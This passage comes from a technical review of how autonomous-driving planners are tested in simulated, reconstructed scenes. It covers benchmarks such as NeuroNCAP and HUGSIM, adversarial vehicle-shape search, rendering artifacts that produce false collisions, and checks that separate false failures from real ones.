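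Without post-processing, the planners hardly reacted. UniAD scored 0.73 points, of which 0.57 came from collision-free runs. Runs with collisions contributed only the other 0.16, so the impacts must have been only about 5% slower than the reference speed on average.

The networks usually detected the stationary cars, since the braking rule avoided more than 90% of those collisions using the same detections. Ljungbergh and colleagues therefore blame the planning, and support this with a comparison of real and rendered images. The rule's failures in the other scenarios are less informative. It can't steer, so it was bound to fail in the frontal ones. In the side scenarios, it probably braked too late, because a car crossing at 8 m/s covers the last 2 metres to the ego vehicle's line in a quarter of a second.

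The braking rule collides about as often as UniAD with post-processing, but it scores much higher because it slows down even when it can't prevent the crash. In the frontal scenarios, it scores 1.80 despite hitting the other car every time, while UniAD scores 0.66.

Post-processing helped most with stationary cars. However, it did not allow enough for the ego vehicle's size, so some corrections were too small and ended in glancing collisions. It also moved each waypoint separately, which in some runs pushed the later waypoints to the wrong side, and the ego vehicle steered into the other car and accelerated just before impact.

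### What hand-designed scenarios can measure

Ljungbergh and colleagues designed each scenario by hand and varied it at random, without targeting a particular planner's weaknesses. This avoids the bias from tailoring scenes to one planner, which makes the others look better by comparison.

A low collision rate on NeuroNCAP doesn't show how a planner would perform in the worst case. A fault might appear only if the actor arrives half a second later or brakes before turning, and random changes to a template are unlikely to produce that. Developers can also prepare a planner for the benchmark's three known types of encounter.

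The number of runs makes the results look more precise than they are. The 100 runs of a scenario share the same street, the same lighting and almost the same approach, so a planner that misjudges one junction may crash in nearly all of them. The benchmark uses only 14 sequences, so a few such places can move the average considerably.

Every run also contains a real danger, so these tests don't penalize a planner that brakes for no reason. *BADAS-3.0* (2026) addresses this with 356 pairs of scenarios based on Euro NCAP's tests. One scenario in each pair contains the hazard and the other doesn't, so needless reactions can be counted as well as collisions. The pairs run in the game-engine simulator CARLA, but the same method should work in a reconstructed scene, where the original log could often serve as the harmless version.

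### Searching for harmful vehicle shapes

Searching for failures in closed loop takes a lot of compute because every trial requires simulating a whole drive. *ADV3D* (Sarva, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports 19.6 GPU-hours for 100 trials on one log, or about 12 minutes each, compared with about 3 seconds in AdvSim.

ADV3D leaves the actors' motion alone and changes the shape of the nearest vehicle in front. This matters to a LiDAR-based system because the shape determines where the points fall. To keep the shapes plausible, Sarva and colleagues start with a library of computer-designed cars, vans and pick-ups. They describe each one by a 3D grid of distances to its surface and use principal component analysis to find the main ways in which the grids differ. A short list of numbers $\mathbf{z}$ is then enough to define a vehicle:

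$$\mathcal{G}(\mathbf{z}) = \text{MarchingCubes}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

The average grid is $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, the columns of $\mathbf{W}$ are the main ways grids differ from it, and the marching cubes algorithm turns the resulting grid into a surface. The search keeps each number within the range found in the library and uses Bayesian optimisation to maximise an objective that adds up detection errors, prediction errors and discomfort in the plans over the whole drive.

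The main experiment used 100 motorway logs of 20 seconds each and two driving systems. System A detects separate objects, and system B predicts which areas are occupied. Sarva and colleagues also ran the search in open loop, with the ego vehicle on its recorded path, and then tested the resulting shapes in closed loop. In the table, precision is out of 100, and jerk is for the path the ego vehicle actually drove.

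| Vehicle shapes | A: precision | A: jerk (m/s³) | B: precision | B: jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.2 | 0.331 | 83.1 | 0.315 |
| Found in open loop | 88.3 | 0.337 | 85.7 | 0.424 |
| Found in closed loop | 80.1 | 0.401 | 78.8 | 0.431 |

The shapes found in open loop had almost no effect on system A once it was driving. The search had exploited views of the vehicle from the recorded path, which the ego vehicle no longer followed. The open-loop shapes made system B's drive almost as jerky as the closed-loop shapes did, although they didn't harm its perception. The case for searching in closed loop is therefore strong for system A and weaker for system B.

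These failures are mostly missed detections, poor forecasts and rough driving. The main results don't include a collision rate, and the changes in jerk are small. In one example, a tiny city car ahead of the ego vehicle leads to errors about another vehicle behind the ego vehicle, and the ego vehicle then brakes sharply.

Sarva and colleagues also tried a traffic model that lets the other actors react, but only on one log. Precision fell from 98.7 to 59.3 with the shape found in open loop and to 52.1 with the one found in closed loop. One log is too few to tell how the choice of actors affects the attack in general.

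The two driving systems are now outdated, but the 2026 RECAST experiment suggests that a vehicle's appearance still matters to newer planners.

### HUGSIM's aggressive actors

HUGSIM, by Zhou and colleagues, makes the attack part of the drive. An aggressive actor repeatedly predicts where the ego vehicle is going, generates a set of drivable paths for itself, and takes the path $i$ with the lowest cost:

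$$C(i) = \min_t \left\lVert s^e_t - s^{a(i)}_t \right\rVert + \lambda\, n_i$$

The first term is the smallest distance there would be between the actor and the ego vehicle's predicted position. In the second term, $n_i$ is the number of other actors that the actor would hit or nearly hit, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for this. If the ego vehicle swerves, the actor makes a new prediction and adjusts its path, much as in *CrashDiffuser*.

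The actor in HUGSIM predicts the ego vehicle's motion from its current state and, like the adversary in *RCG*, has no access to the planner's next plan. But its cost function doesn't depend on whether the ego vehicle can still avoid a collision. HUGSIM can therefore produce collisions that no planner could avoid, unlike methods that keep the ego vehicle within a feasible region.

Zhou and colleagues built more than 400 scenarios from over 70 recorded sequences. The easy scenarios have static or replayed traffic, the medium ones have traffic that follows IDM or moves at constant speed, and the hard and extreme ones have aggressive actors. To make an attack milder, the program picks at random from the best few paths or replans less often. The extreme scenarios have more attackers, which replan more often and are more likely to take the most dangerous path.

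HUGSIM's score also covers more than collisions:

$$\text{HD-Score} = R_c \times \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \text{NC}_t \cdot \text{DAC}_t \cdot \frac{w_1\,\text{TTC}_t + w_2\,\text{COM}_t}{w_1 + w_2}$$

$R_c$ is the share of the route completed. NC drops if the ego vehicle hits something, and DAC drops if it leaves the road. Either can reduce the score for that moment to zero. TTC and COM raise the score for a safe time-to-collision and a comfortable ride. A planner that drives perfectly for a third of the route and then crashes scores about 0.33. One that never moves scores zero, even if it hits nothing.

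### Newer planners

Researchers still use NeuroNCAP to evaluate new planners, as *PrismAD* (2026) does, and recent planners generally do better on it than UniAD and VAD. The table gives average collision rates from three sources, measured before the planners had any training on generated dangerous scenes. In the first column, the results for UniAD and VAD include post-processing.

| Planner | Ljungbergh and colleagues | Theocharous and colleagues | Seyam and colleagues |
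|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (2023) | 68.7% | 66.7% | Not tested |
| VAD (2023) | 50.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DiffusionDrive (2025) | Not tested | Not tested | 37.5% |
| SparseDrive (2025) | Not tested | 52.7% | 28.0% |

The two teams' results agree well for UniAD but not for SparseDrive. They differ most in the runs with stationary cars, where Theocharous and colleagues report collisions in 56.3% of runs and Seyam and colleagues report an average score of 4.935. Since every collision lowers a run's score by at least one point, at most 6.5% of Seyam and colleagues' runs can have ended in one. Random variation can't account for this difference. The two teams may have run SparseDrive with different settings, and Ljungbergh and colleagues' results show how much post-processing alone can matter. Until someone explains the difference, it's hard to say how much better SparseDrive is than VAD.

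If Seyam and colleagues' figures are right, planners now avoid most stationary cars but still often hit moving ones. DiffusionDrive hit the other car in 6.8% of stationary runs, 57% of frontal runs and 50% of side runs. Most side collisions seem avoidable, since SparseDrive's average score in the side scenarios was 4.907 after further training, which means it collided in at most about 9% of them. The frontal scenarios remain the hardest for both planners even after that training.

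On HUGSIM, Lin and colleagues tested UniAD, VAD and LTF, a camera-only version of TransFuser. They also tested versions with two added networks, one that proposes corrections to the plan and one that picks the most promising correction. The 70 ordinary scenes have replayed traffic and were not used to train the added networks. The 10 dangerous scenes have aggressive actors. All scores below are out of 100.

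| Planner | HD-Score, ordinary scenes | Route completed, dangerous scenes | HD-Score, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 22.2 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| VAD | 29.3 | 25.4 | 16.0 |
| LTF | 41.9 | 35.1 | 24.2 |
| UniAD, adapted | 60.9 | 95.1 | 70.4 |
| VAD, adapted | 61.2 | 96.6 | 74.7 |
| LTF, adapted | 57.0 | 87.3 | 56.3 |

The improvement is large, but HUGSIM produced both the training data and the tests, so the added networks may have learned some of its peculiarities. Oddly, the adapted UniAD and VAD also score higher in the dangerous scenes than in the ordinary ones. This may be chance, since there are only 10 dangerous scenes, or the attacks may not be very difficult for a planner that can complete the route.

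Lin and colleagues note that mismatched vehicle box sizes cause some false collision signals in HUGSIM, although most of these don't end the run. Planners that barely move can also score well on HUGSIM's collision measure. A simple network without cameras scored 93.5 for avoiding collisions in the dangerous scenes, the best result in the comparison, but completed only 4.9% of the route.

In DecoupleGS, a simulator by Li and colleagues (2026), UniAD outperforms VAD at every difficulty level, whereas VAD does better on HUGSIM and, with post-processing, on NeuroNCAP. UniAD succeeds in 85% of easy runs and 31% of extreme ones, compared with 81.5% and 22% for VAD. DecoupleGS also makes the traffic denser, the lighting worse and the actors more aggressive as the difficulty rises, so the fall in success rate can't be attributed to the attacks alone.

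## How rendering errors produce false failures

A planner can hit a simulated car because it planned badly or because the image of the car was wrong. These causes are hard to tell apart in a closed-loop test, because an error in one image changes where the ego vehicle goes, which changes every later image.

### From a missing door to a collision

If the ego vehicle in a log trails a saloon in the next lane and never draws level with it, the saloon's back is reconstructed well but its side is reconstructed poorly. A search program then makes the saloon cut in. When the saloon is 10 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side, the ego vehicle sees it at an angle of 19 degrees from straight behind. The saloon's turn into the lane adds as much as 13 degrees, which brings more of the poorly reconstructed side into view.

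Suppose the planner mistakes the damaged saloon for something smaller or further away and takes one more planning cycle (half a second in RECAST) to react. In the earlier cut-in example, an ego vehicle that started braking as the actor's side reached the lane line needed a deceleration of 1.7 m/s². Starting half a second later, it needed 5.0 m/s², so the rendering artifact would turn gentle braking into hard braking.

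The ego vehicle is now closer to the saloon than it would have been, and it may also have swerved. The viewing angle from 5 metres behind and 4.5 metres to the side is 42 degrees even before the saloon turns. The log contains no images from such a position, so the next image is likely to be worse than the last, and the planner has less time to recover.

Much of the noise in real sensors changes from frame to frame, so a planner that misreads one frame can often correct itself in the next. But a hole in a reconstructed car stays in the same place on the car and can mislead the planner in every cycle. Zhao and colleagues warn that this feedback between images and driving makes closed-loop failures harder to attribute to the planner.

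Not every artifact causes a collision. The planner may recognise the saloon from its intact rear, or leave enough room to avoid it even after reacting late. Measuring how often artifacts change the outcome requires an experiment that varies only the rendering.

### One planner and seven versions of the same car

Zhao and colleagues ran such an experiment with GTRS-Dense, an end-to-end planner from 2025. They chose nine scenes from Waymo's public dataset, picked one vehicle in each as the perturbed actor and removed all other moving traffic. The actor cut in, approached from the opposite direction or stood still facing the ego vehicle. Each motion had two settings for distance and speed, which gave 54 encounters of 16 seconds each.

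The researchers repeated all 54 with seven versions of the scene. They built the streets with two reconstruction methods, Street Gaussians and OmniRe. The car was either the native one, which the same method had rebuilt from the log, or a complete one from a generative model. TRELLIS is the general image-to-3D model that RECAST adapts to real cars. The actor moved identically in every version. The simulator always used the car's logged bounding box to detect collisions, so a generated car that was slightly too large couldn't affect the count.

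| Street | Car | Runs without a collision | Average minimum time-to-collision | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street Gaussians | Native | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 0.80 s | 16.8% |
| Street Gaussians | TRELLIS | 33 of 54 (61.1%) | 2.12 s | 16.8% |
| Street Gaussians | *Asset Harvester* | 30 of 54 (55.6%) | 2.07 s | 17.1% |
| Street Gaussians | RECAST | 34 of 54 (63.0%) | 2.15 s | 17.6% |
| OmniRe | Native | 19 of 54 (35.2%) | 1.18 s | 16.7% |
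| OmniRe | TRELLIS | 32 of 54 (59.3%) | 2.14 s | 16.7% |
| OmniRe | *Asset Harvester* | 33 of 54 (61.1%) | 2.12 s | 16.4% |

In the Street Gaussians scenes, replacing the native car with RECAST's raised the share of collision-free runs by 40.7 percentage points. This means at least 22 of the 54 encounters changed from a collision to no collision when only the car's appearance changed. Zhao and colleagues resampled the nine scenes 200,000 times, keeping each scene's six runs together, and got a 95% interval of 25.9 to 55.6 points for the increase.

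All the complete cars did about equally well, and RECAST beat the unadapted TRELLIS by a single run. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using a complete car, but not for choosing RECAST over the other methods.

Image-quality scores would not have predicted these results, so a tester can't use them to estimate how many failures are false. OmniRe's native cars scored slightly worse than those of Street Gaussians on the Fréchet distance from real images (197.4 against 193.6), yet the planner avoided seven more collisions when the scenes used OmniRe's cars.

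The time-to-collision figures mostly repeat the collision counts. Zhao and colleagues took the lowest predicted value in each run, capped it at 4 seconds and averaged over all runs. If the runs with collisions contributed roughly zero, the collision-free runs averaged about 3.6 seconds with the native Street Gaussians cars and 3.4 seconds with RECAST's. So the planner seems to have either kept well clear of the car or driven into it, with few near misses.

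Route completion stayed near 17% for every version. This is surprising because the metric counts distance only up to a collision, so avoiding more collisions should increase it. The planner probably avoided many collisions by stopping. When an oncoming or stationary car blocks the lane, an ego vehicle that stops in front of it gets no further than one that hits it. A breakdown by type of encounter would help confirm this.

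### What the RECAST result leaves open

The experiment has no real-world reference, so neither 22.2% nor 63.0% is known to be correct. The native cars may have been harder to recognise than real cars, but the generated cars may have been easier, because they are cleaner and sharper than a real car in glare or rain.

If RECAST's generated cars were the accurate ones, at least 22 of the 42 collisions with native Street Gaussians cars were false failures. Some of the 20 collisions that remained with RECAST's cars could also be false, for example because of errors in the rendered street, which both versions share. Others may have been impossible to avoid, since the researchers didn't check that each encounter had a collision-free path.

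The experiment also tested only one planner, so the interval reflects variation between nine scenes but not between planners. A system that also uses LiDAR might cope better with wrong colours, although the ADV3D attacks showed that LiDAR-based systems can be sensitive to a vehicle's shape. Zhao and colleagues measured how the ego vehicle drove rather than what the planner recognised. GTRS-Dense may have missed the damaged cars, or detected them and misjudged where they were going.

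*Cam2Sim* includes real reference runs. It reports that a camera-based driving system behaved more like it did on the real road when given Gaussian splatting images than when given ordinary simulator graphics. This supports using reconstructed scenes over game-engine ones, but the paper doesn't measure how many failures in a reconstructed scene are false.

### Image quality away from the recorded path

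Rendered images are most reliable close to the cameras' original path. Lin and colleagues ran three end-to-end planners on real nuScenes images and on Gaussian-splatting renderings of the same scenes. In this open-loop test, the planners' average errors were very similar on both, which Lin and colleagues take as confirmation that the simulator is faithful.

That conclusion holds only near the recorded path. In closed loop, where the planners did much worse, the ego vehicle had left the recorded viewpoints, so some of the decline could come from rendering errors rather than accumulating planning errors. To limit this problem when generating training data, Lin and colleagues discard any drive that strays too far from the log.

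NVIDIA tested more directly how quality changes with distance. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares NuRec, the company's Gaussian splatting simulator, with OmniDreams, a newer model that generates video from a starting image, a text description and a moving map of the lanes and actors. The researchers ran driving systems in both simulators and saved their paths. They then replayed every path through both simulators and grouped the videos by the path's average distance from the recorded drive.

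NuRec and OmniDreams produced about equally realistic videos near the recorded drive. Further away, NuRec's videos got worse rapidly, while OmniDreams' stayed much more stable. The comparison used a Fréchet distance between sets of videos, which measures whether they look like real driving but not whether they show the right street. A generative model can produce a convincing junction that doesn't exist. NVIDIA makes both products, so an independent comparison would be useful.

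Errors in a reconstructed scene depend mainly on where the ego vehicle is, but errors in a generated scene also grow with time. OmniDreams has this problem because it builds each new stretch of video on what it has already generated. In 20-second runs, its Fréchet distance from real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five, even after extra training meant to prevent this.

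NVIDIA's collision tests avoid the worst of NuRec's images by counting an incident only while the ego vehicle is within 4 metres of its recorded path. Under this rule, four driving systems ranked in the same order in NuRec and the newer simulator. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* overstates this result by calling it direct evidence that the newer simulator is a faithful stand-in for the real world. Three of the four systems were the same model with four, two and one cameras, which are easy to rank, and the results were compared with NuRec rather than with actual driving.

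In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), Goff, Hogan and colleagues at comma.ai, a driver-assistance software company, typically apply a similar limit, keeping simulated cameras within 4 metres of the real ones. Their simulator is simpler than a reconstructed scene. It estimates the depth of every pixel in a recorded image, shifts the pixels to where a displaced camera would see them and fills in the gaps.

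Four metres is slightly more than the width of a lane, so a limit like this allows an ordinary lane change, but not an ego vehicle swerving across two lanes or running off the road to avoid a crash. It removes many false failures but also leaves the most violent manoeuvres untested.

The limit also doesn't guarantee a good image of the perturbed actor. If the ego vehicle brakes without steering, it stays on its recorded path and the street still looks right. But it reaches each point later than it did in the log, so the simulator may have to render the other cars from angles the cameras never recorded.

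### LiDAR data from the next lane

In *LiDAR-GS++*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of quality in simulated LiDAR scans against real data. They used Para-Lane, a dataset with scans from neighbouring lanes of the same road. They rebuilt each scene from the scans of one lane, simulated a scan from the next lane, 3.5 metres away, and compared it with the real scan from there. As a control, they held back every tenth scan in the original lane and simulated those too.

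The table shows the Chamfer distance, which measures how far the points in one scan are from the nearest points in the other. Lower is better.

| Method | Original lane | Next lane | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR4D | 0.112 | 1.518 | 13.6 times |
| LiDAR-RT | 0.159 | 0.482 | 3.0 times |
| GS-LiDAR | 0.086 | 0.305 | 3.5 times |
| LiDAR-GS | 0.090 | 0.270 | 3.0 times |
| LiDAR-GS++ | 0.079 | 0.102 | 1.3 times |

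Scores in the original lane are a poor predictor of this. GS-LiDAR and LiDAR4D have similar scores there, but in the next lane LiDAR4D's error is five times as large. An ego vehicle that changes lanes to avoid a cut-in would therefore receive much less accurate data mid-manoeuvre.

LiDAR-GS++ loses the least accuracy because it adds generated data. Chen and colleagues trained a diffusion model to turn degraded scans into clean ones and applied it to the scans simulated from the next lane. They then used the cleaned scans to correct the scene, but only where the depth in the first reconstruction was uncertain. When they used the cleaned scans everywhere, the error in the next lane was 0.163 instead of 0.102, because the diffusion model introduced mistakes into places that were already accurate.

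The Para-Lane results come from only three clips and measure the accuracy of the scans, so they don't show whether a driving system would react differently. An older paper, *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (2023), tested detectors on real driving scenarios and recreated them in a simulator, so that the real and simulated data contained the same situations. Detectors still did best when their training and test data were both real or both simulated, so differences in traffic couldn't explain the whole performance gap. The simulator's modelled environment lacked some roadside objects, and newer reconstruction methods are probably more realistic, at least near the recorded path. Neither study tests whether a LiDAR error leads to a collision.

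### Errors that hide real failures

Rendering errors can also make a driving system look safer than it is. Suppose a reconstruction leaves a patch of floating debris above the road, and the planner slows down for it just before the perturbed actor cuts in. The lower speed gives the ego vehicle enough room to avoid a crash that would have happened with real sensor data. A test that counts only collisions records this as a success.

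Simulated data can also be easier for a detector than real data. In the LiDARsim study, the detector had slightly higher average precision on simulated sweeps than on real ones at the stricter overlap threshold.

The clearest example comes from Goff and colleagues, who trained planners in comma.ai's simulator. Artifacts get stronger as the simulated camera moves away from the recorded position, so their strength indicates how far the car has drifted from the human driver's path. Goff and colleagues report that a planner can learn to choose its next action from this cue, which they call cheating. Such a planner might steer back to the middle of the lane perfectly in the simulator, then fail on a real road, where the cue doesn't exist. Another test in the same simulator wouldn't reveal the problem.

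To remedy this, they limit how much information the image-processing part of the planner can pass on by adding random noise to its output during training. The noise restricts the output to roughly 700 bits, which they intend to be too little capacity for details such as artifacts.

A planner trained this way passed all 24 lane-centring tests in MetaDrive, a separate simulator with its own computer graphics. Users also drove 47,047 real trips with it, and it steered for 48% of the distance. It therefore can't have relied entirely on the artifacts. Goff and colleagues don't give results for a planner without the information limit, so it's unclear how large the problem was or how much the limit helped.

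A planner trained only on real images cannot have learned this shortcut. The risk is greater when the same simulator supplies both the training data and the test, as it did for the adapted planners on HUGSIM.

Removing false failures can also hide real ones. Theocharous and colleagues run a detector on each finished scene to verify that the perturbed actor is still recognisable, and remove remaining rendering failures by eye. This is a sensible way to remove malformed cars, especially for training data. But the detector can also miss a real car, for instance one at an unusual angle or in poor light. The filter then removes the scene, and with it a perception failure that a tester would want to find.

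False and hidden failures can cancel out in a collision rate. If the simulator records ten false collisions and misses ten real ones, the total is correct, but an engineer who examines the recorded collisions will investigate ten faults that don't exist and never see the ten real collisions that the simulator missed.

### Why a search selects simulator errors

A search program receives only a score for each run, and that score includes the effects of any simulator error. For candidate $i$, the measured score is

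$$\hat{S}_i = S_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $S_i$ is the score the run would have had with real sensor data and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part due to the simulator. The errors may average zero over all candidates, but the program keeps the candidate with the highest score, and a high score is more likely when the error is large and positive.

AdvSim keeps the worst of 75 attempts. Suppose all 75 are equally dangerous in reality and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The largest of the 75 errors is on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so AdvSim would report one attempt as unusually dangerous solely because of its error. With 1,000 attempts, the average rises to about 3.2 standard deviations, so a longer search tends to select a larger error.

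Real candidates also differ in how dangerous they are. If the true scores are normally distributed too, with standard deviation $\sigma_S$ and no relation to the errors, the average error in the selected candidate is

$$E[\varepsilon_{\text{selected}}] \approx 2.4\,\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}}$$

When the true scores and the errors vary equally, the selected candidate has an error of 1.7 standard deviations, and error accounts for half of its lead over the average candidate. When the true scores vary three times as much as the errors, error accounts for only a tenth of the lead. The simulator used in a search can therefore be imperfect, as long as its errors are small compared with the real differences between candidates.

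Errors in a real search are correlated because similar paths show the actor from similar angles and so share artifacts. This leaves fewer than 75 separate chances of a large error, but it also gives the search a pattern to follow. If turning a car by 30 degrees exposes a hole and raises the loss, Bayesian optimisation will predict high losses for similar turns and try more of them. Rerunning the same test won't show that the failure is false, because the renderer will draw the same hole.

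The search by Seyam and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses true positions instead of images. But it can select for errors in its copy of the planner, which may be one reason a third or more of the collisions it predicted on ordinary driving data didn't happen with the real planner.

The same difficulty arises when a program selects training examples. *SimVTA* (2026), a method for training driving models on simulated video, scores examples by the model's prediction error. The paper acknowledges that a high error can mean either that the model has something to learn or that the simulated images are poor.

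The share of reported failures that are real also depends on how often the driving system truly fails. Suppose a hypothetical program tests 1,000 candidate scenarios, the system would truly fail in 5% of them, and artifacts cause a failure in 10% of the rest. The program would report 50 real failures and 95 false ones, so only about a third of the reported failures would be real.

| Candidates with a real failure | Artifact failures among the rest | Failures reported per 1,000 | Share that are real |
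|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 145 | 34% |
| 5% | 2% | 69 | 72% |
| 1% | 10% | 109 | 9% |

In the last row, the driving system improves but the simulator doesn't. Real failures become five times rarer while the number of false ones hardly changes, so almost every failure on the list is false. A simulator that is good enough to find faults in a weak planner may therefore be of little use for testing a strong one.

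Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested how often failures found by a search depend on the simulator. They searched for roads on which lane-keeping systems would leave their lane, using three simulators with different graphics and physics, none based on reconstructed logs. After searching in one simulator, they ran a sample of the failures five times in each of the other two. They counted a failure as valid only if it happened every time, and on average 47% were valid.

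Searching in two simulators at once raised this to 70% in the third. Part of the improvement comes from the test itself, because those failures had already occurred in two simulators before they were checked in the third. Sorokin and colleagues compare kinds of search with each other, not with random testing, so the 47% doesn't show how much of the problem came from selection. It also isn't an estimate for reconstructed scenes, where the errors are different. Since no real car drove these roads, a failure in all three simulators could still come from an error they share.

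## Checks that separate false failures from real ones

When a collision occurs in a reconstructed scene, engineers usually have no real sensor data to compare it with, because the collision never happened on the road. They have to look for rendering errors indirectly, by changing one part of the test and checking whether the driving system still fails.

### Rendering the original drive

Only the recorded drive has real images to compare with rendered ones. Engineers can reconstruct the drive without moving any actor, render images from the recorded camera positions, and run the driving system on both the real and rendered images. The difference in the system's behaviour is the *real-to-sim gap* for that drive.

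Ljungbergh and colleagues did this for the 14 nuScenes sequences used in NeuroNCAP. In the table, path error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, and the detection score is a combined measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

| Planner | Images | Path error over 1 s | Path error over 3 s | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Real | 0.44 m | 1.16 m | 0.490 |
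| UniAD | Rendered | 0.47 m | 1.24 m | 0.489 |
| VAD | Real | 0.43 m | 1.01 m | 0.449 |
| VAD | Rendered | 0.44 m | 1.16 m | 0.413 |

Ljungbergh and colleagues consider VAD's lower detection score acceptable because most objects in this comparison were further away, and so harder to see, than the car they insert in their tests. But they also list very close objects as a source of artifacts, so a short distance has a drawback too.

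Path error can hide large changes in the plan. If a plan runs 0.6 metres to the left of the human path on real images and 0.6 metres to the right on rendered ones, the error is the same but the plans are 1.2 metres apart. It is better to compare the two plans directly. *FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) does this for UniAD, using images from a Gaussian splatting method called SplatAD. The plans differed by 0.31 metres on average when only the current images were rendered, and by 0.61 metres when the earlier ones were too. UniAD carries information over from earlier frames, so rendering errors can affect later plans. The larger figure is the relevant one for a closed-loop test, because the planner receives rendered images throughout. It is much larger than the 0.08-metre change in UniAD's path error in NeuroNCAP, although the renderer and the choice of scenes also differ.

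A large gap in this check is a bad sign, because the renderer has changed the system's behaviour even where the renderer has the most data. A small gap shows only that the images are good along the recorded path, with every car in its logged position. It is weak evidence that they will still be good when a search turns the unseen side of a car towards the camera.

### Checking whether the network found the perturbed actor

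An edited scene has no real images, but the simulator stores the perturbed actor's true position, so engineers can check whether the actor is on the planner's list of detected objects. If the actor is missing, either the detection network has a real weakness or the actor was badly rendered. If the actor is listed, the image was at least good enough for detection.

Ljungbergh and colleagues measured recall, the share of cases in which the network found the actor, at different distances:

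| Scenario | Planner | 5–15 m | 15–25 m | 25–35 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | UniAD | 97% | 98% | 89% |
| Stationary | VAD | 100% | 96% | 70% |
| Frontal | UniAD | 83% | 97% | 90% |
| Frontal | VAD | 96% | 97% | 70% |
| Side | UniAD | 92% | 96% | 65% |
| Side | VAD | 90% | 64% | 44% |

They argue that recall above 80% between 5 and 25 metres should be enough for a planner to avoid the collision. The exception is VAD in the side scenarios, where recall is 64% at 15 to 25 metres. This is partly because VAD covers only 15 metres to each side, and a car on a side road may be further away. That limit doesn't explain UniAD's 65% recall at 25 to 35 metres. The study also has no recall figures for real cars in similar positions, so it's unclear whether a real car coming out of a side road would be easier to detect.

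The matching rule is lenient. A detection counts if it overlaps the actor at all or if its centre is within 2 metres of the actor's. Ljungbergh and colleagues chose this rule because distance estimates from cameras are imprecise even with real images. But a car halfway through a lane change is only about 1.75 metres from the middle of its old lane, so a detection that still placed it in the middle of that lane would count as correct, even though the mistake could cause a crash.

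The networks' forecasts were worse than their detections. In the side scenarios, with the actor 5 to 15 metres away, UniAD's forecast for three seconds ahead matched the actor's position in 72% of cases and VAD's in 56%. A planner relies on that forecast to give way to a crossing car.

Seyam and colleagues ran a similar check on newer planners and attribute the collisions to planning, because the networks had detected the other car in about 96% of them. But DiffusionDrive detected the car in 93.1% of all runs, so the figure for collisions is not unusual. Runs with a missed car ended in a collision less often (about 17%) than runs with a detected one (30%), mostly because the missed cars tended to be stationary and the planner avoided all of the stationary ones. The network probably detected some of these cars for part of the run, since a car counts as missed if the network finds it in fewer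 than half of the frames. Even so, the result suggests that the detection list is a poor guide to what the planner responds to.

One possible reason is that the planning part of an end-to-end planner generally works from internal features rather than the list of detected objects. These features are large arrays of numbers that the network computes from the images, and the detector uses them too. A hole in a car's side could distort the features that affect the plan while leaving the detector able to place a box around the car.

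Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that detection and planning can change separately. They compared UniAD's output on real images with its output on three simulated sources:

| Source, half a second ahead | Overlap with detections from real images | Distance from the plan based on real images |
|---|---|---|
| SplatAD, rendered current images | 0.75 | 0.31 m |
| DreamForge, generated video | 0.65 | 0.30 m |
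| FlowSim, no images | 0.68 | 0.53 m |

DreamForge changed the detections most but the plan least. So a detected actor doesn't prove that the planner received intact features.

### True positions and braking rules

In a modular system, engineers can also bypass perception by giving the planner the true positions of all actors and repeating the run. If the vehicle still collides, rendering errors aren't needed to explain the failure. If it avoids the collision, the cause is in the images, the perception software or both, and this check can't separate them.

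For an end-to-end planner, engineers can rerun the scenario with a copy like the one Seyam and colleagues built for their search. The copy's adapter was trained on features the planner had computed from real images, so the planning part receives roughly what it would on a real road. If the copy also crashes, a badly rendered car can't be the reason. A safe run is weaker evidence of a false failure, because the copy misses many of the real planner's collisions.

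The opposite approach keeps the perception network and replaces the planner, as Ljungbergh and colleagues did with their braking rule. The rule avoided most of the stationary cars, which it could only do if the network had detected them in the rendered images. This is good evidence that UniAD and VAD's many collisions in those scenarios didn't happen because the rendered cars were undetectable.

The rule would probably have crashed in the frontal and side scenarios even with perfect detections, because it can't steer and brakes for a crossing car only in the last 2 metres. Its crashes there are therefore not evidence against the renderer. For these scenarios, the evidence in favour of the renderer is mainly the recall figures, which are weakest for side encounters.

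A simple control is to run the rule with true positions first. If it still crashes, the encounter can't be used to test the images in this way. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) uses a stricter criterion for its own braking tests. It calls a collision preventable only if it isn't a side or rear impact and the need to brake, judged from true positions, arose at least

$$t = \frac{v}{6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.4\ \text{s}$$

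before contact, where $v$ is the ego vehicle's speed. At 10 m/s this is about 2.1 seconds. Most collisions on the paper's 155 simulated routes were not preventable by braking. For NeuroNCAP, a tester would also have to exclude oncoming cars, which can hit an ego vehicle that has already stopped.

Even in the stationary scenarios, the braking rule and the planner didn't receive the same images. Each drove its own run, and a planner that swerves receives images of the car from other angles. Engineers can avoid this by running the rule on the images from the planner's failed run and noting when it would have braked. This still tests only the detections, not the features that the planner used.

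### Repeating the failure in another simulator

A failure caused by one simulator's artifacts may disappear in another. In the lane-keeping study by Sorokin and colleagues, the share of failures from a two-simulator search that recurred in the third simulator varied widely between driving systems:

| Simulators used in the search | DAVE-2 | TCP |
|---|---|---|
| BeamNG and Donkey | 99% | 25% |
| BeamNG and Udacity | 55% | 80% |

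DAVE-2 is a simple convolutional network that steers from camera images, and TCP also uses planned waypoints. Of the two pairs of simulators, the one that worked better for one system worked worse for the other, so a tester can't assume that a pair that suited one system will suit a new one.

Using two simulators didn't necessarily uncover more faults. For DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair of simulators, but also many more invalid ones. The main benefit of that pair was less time spent on false failures.

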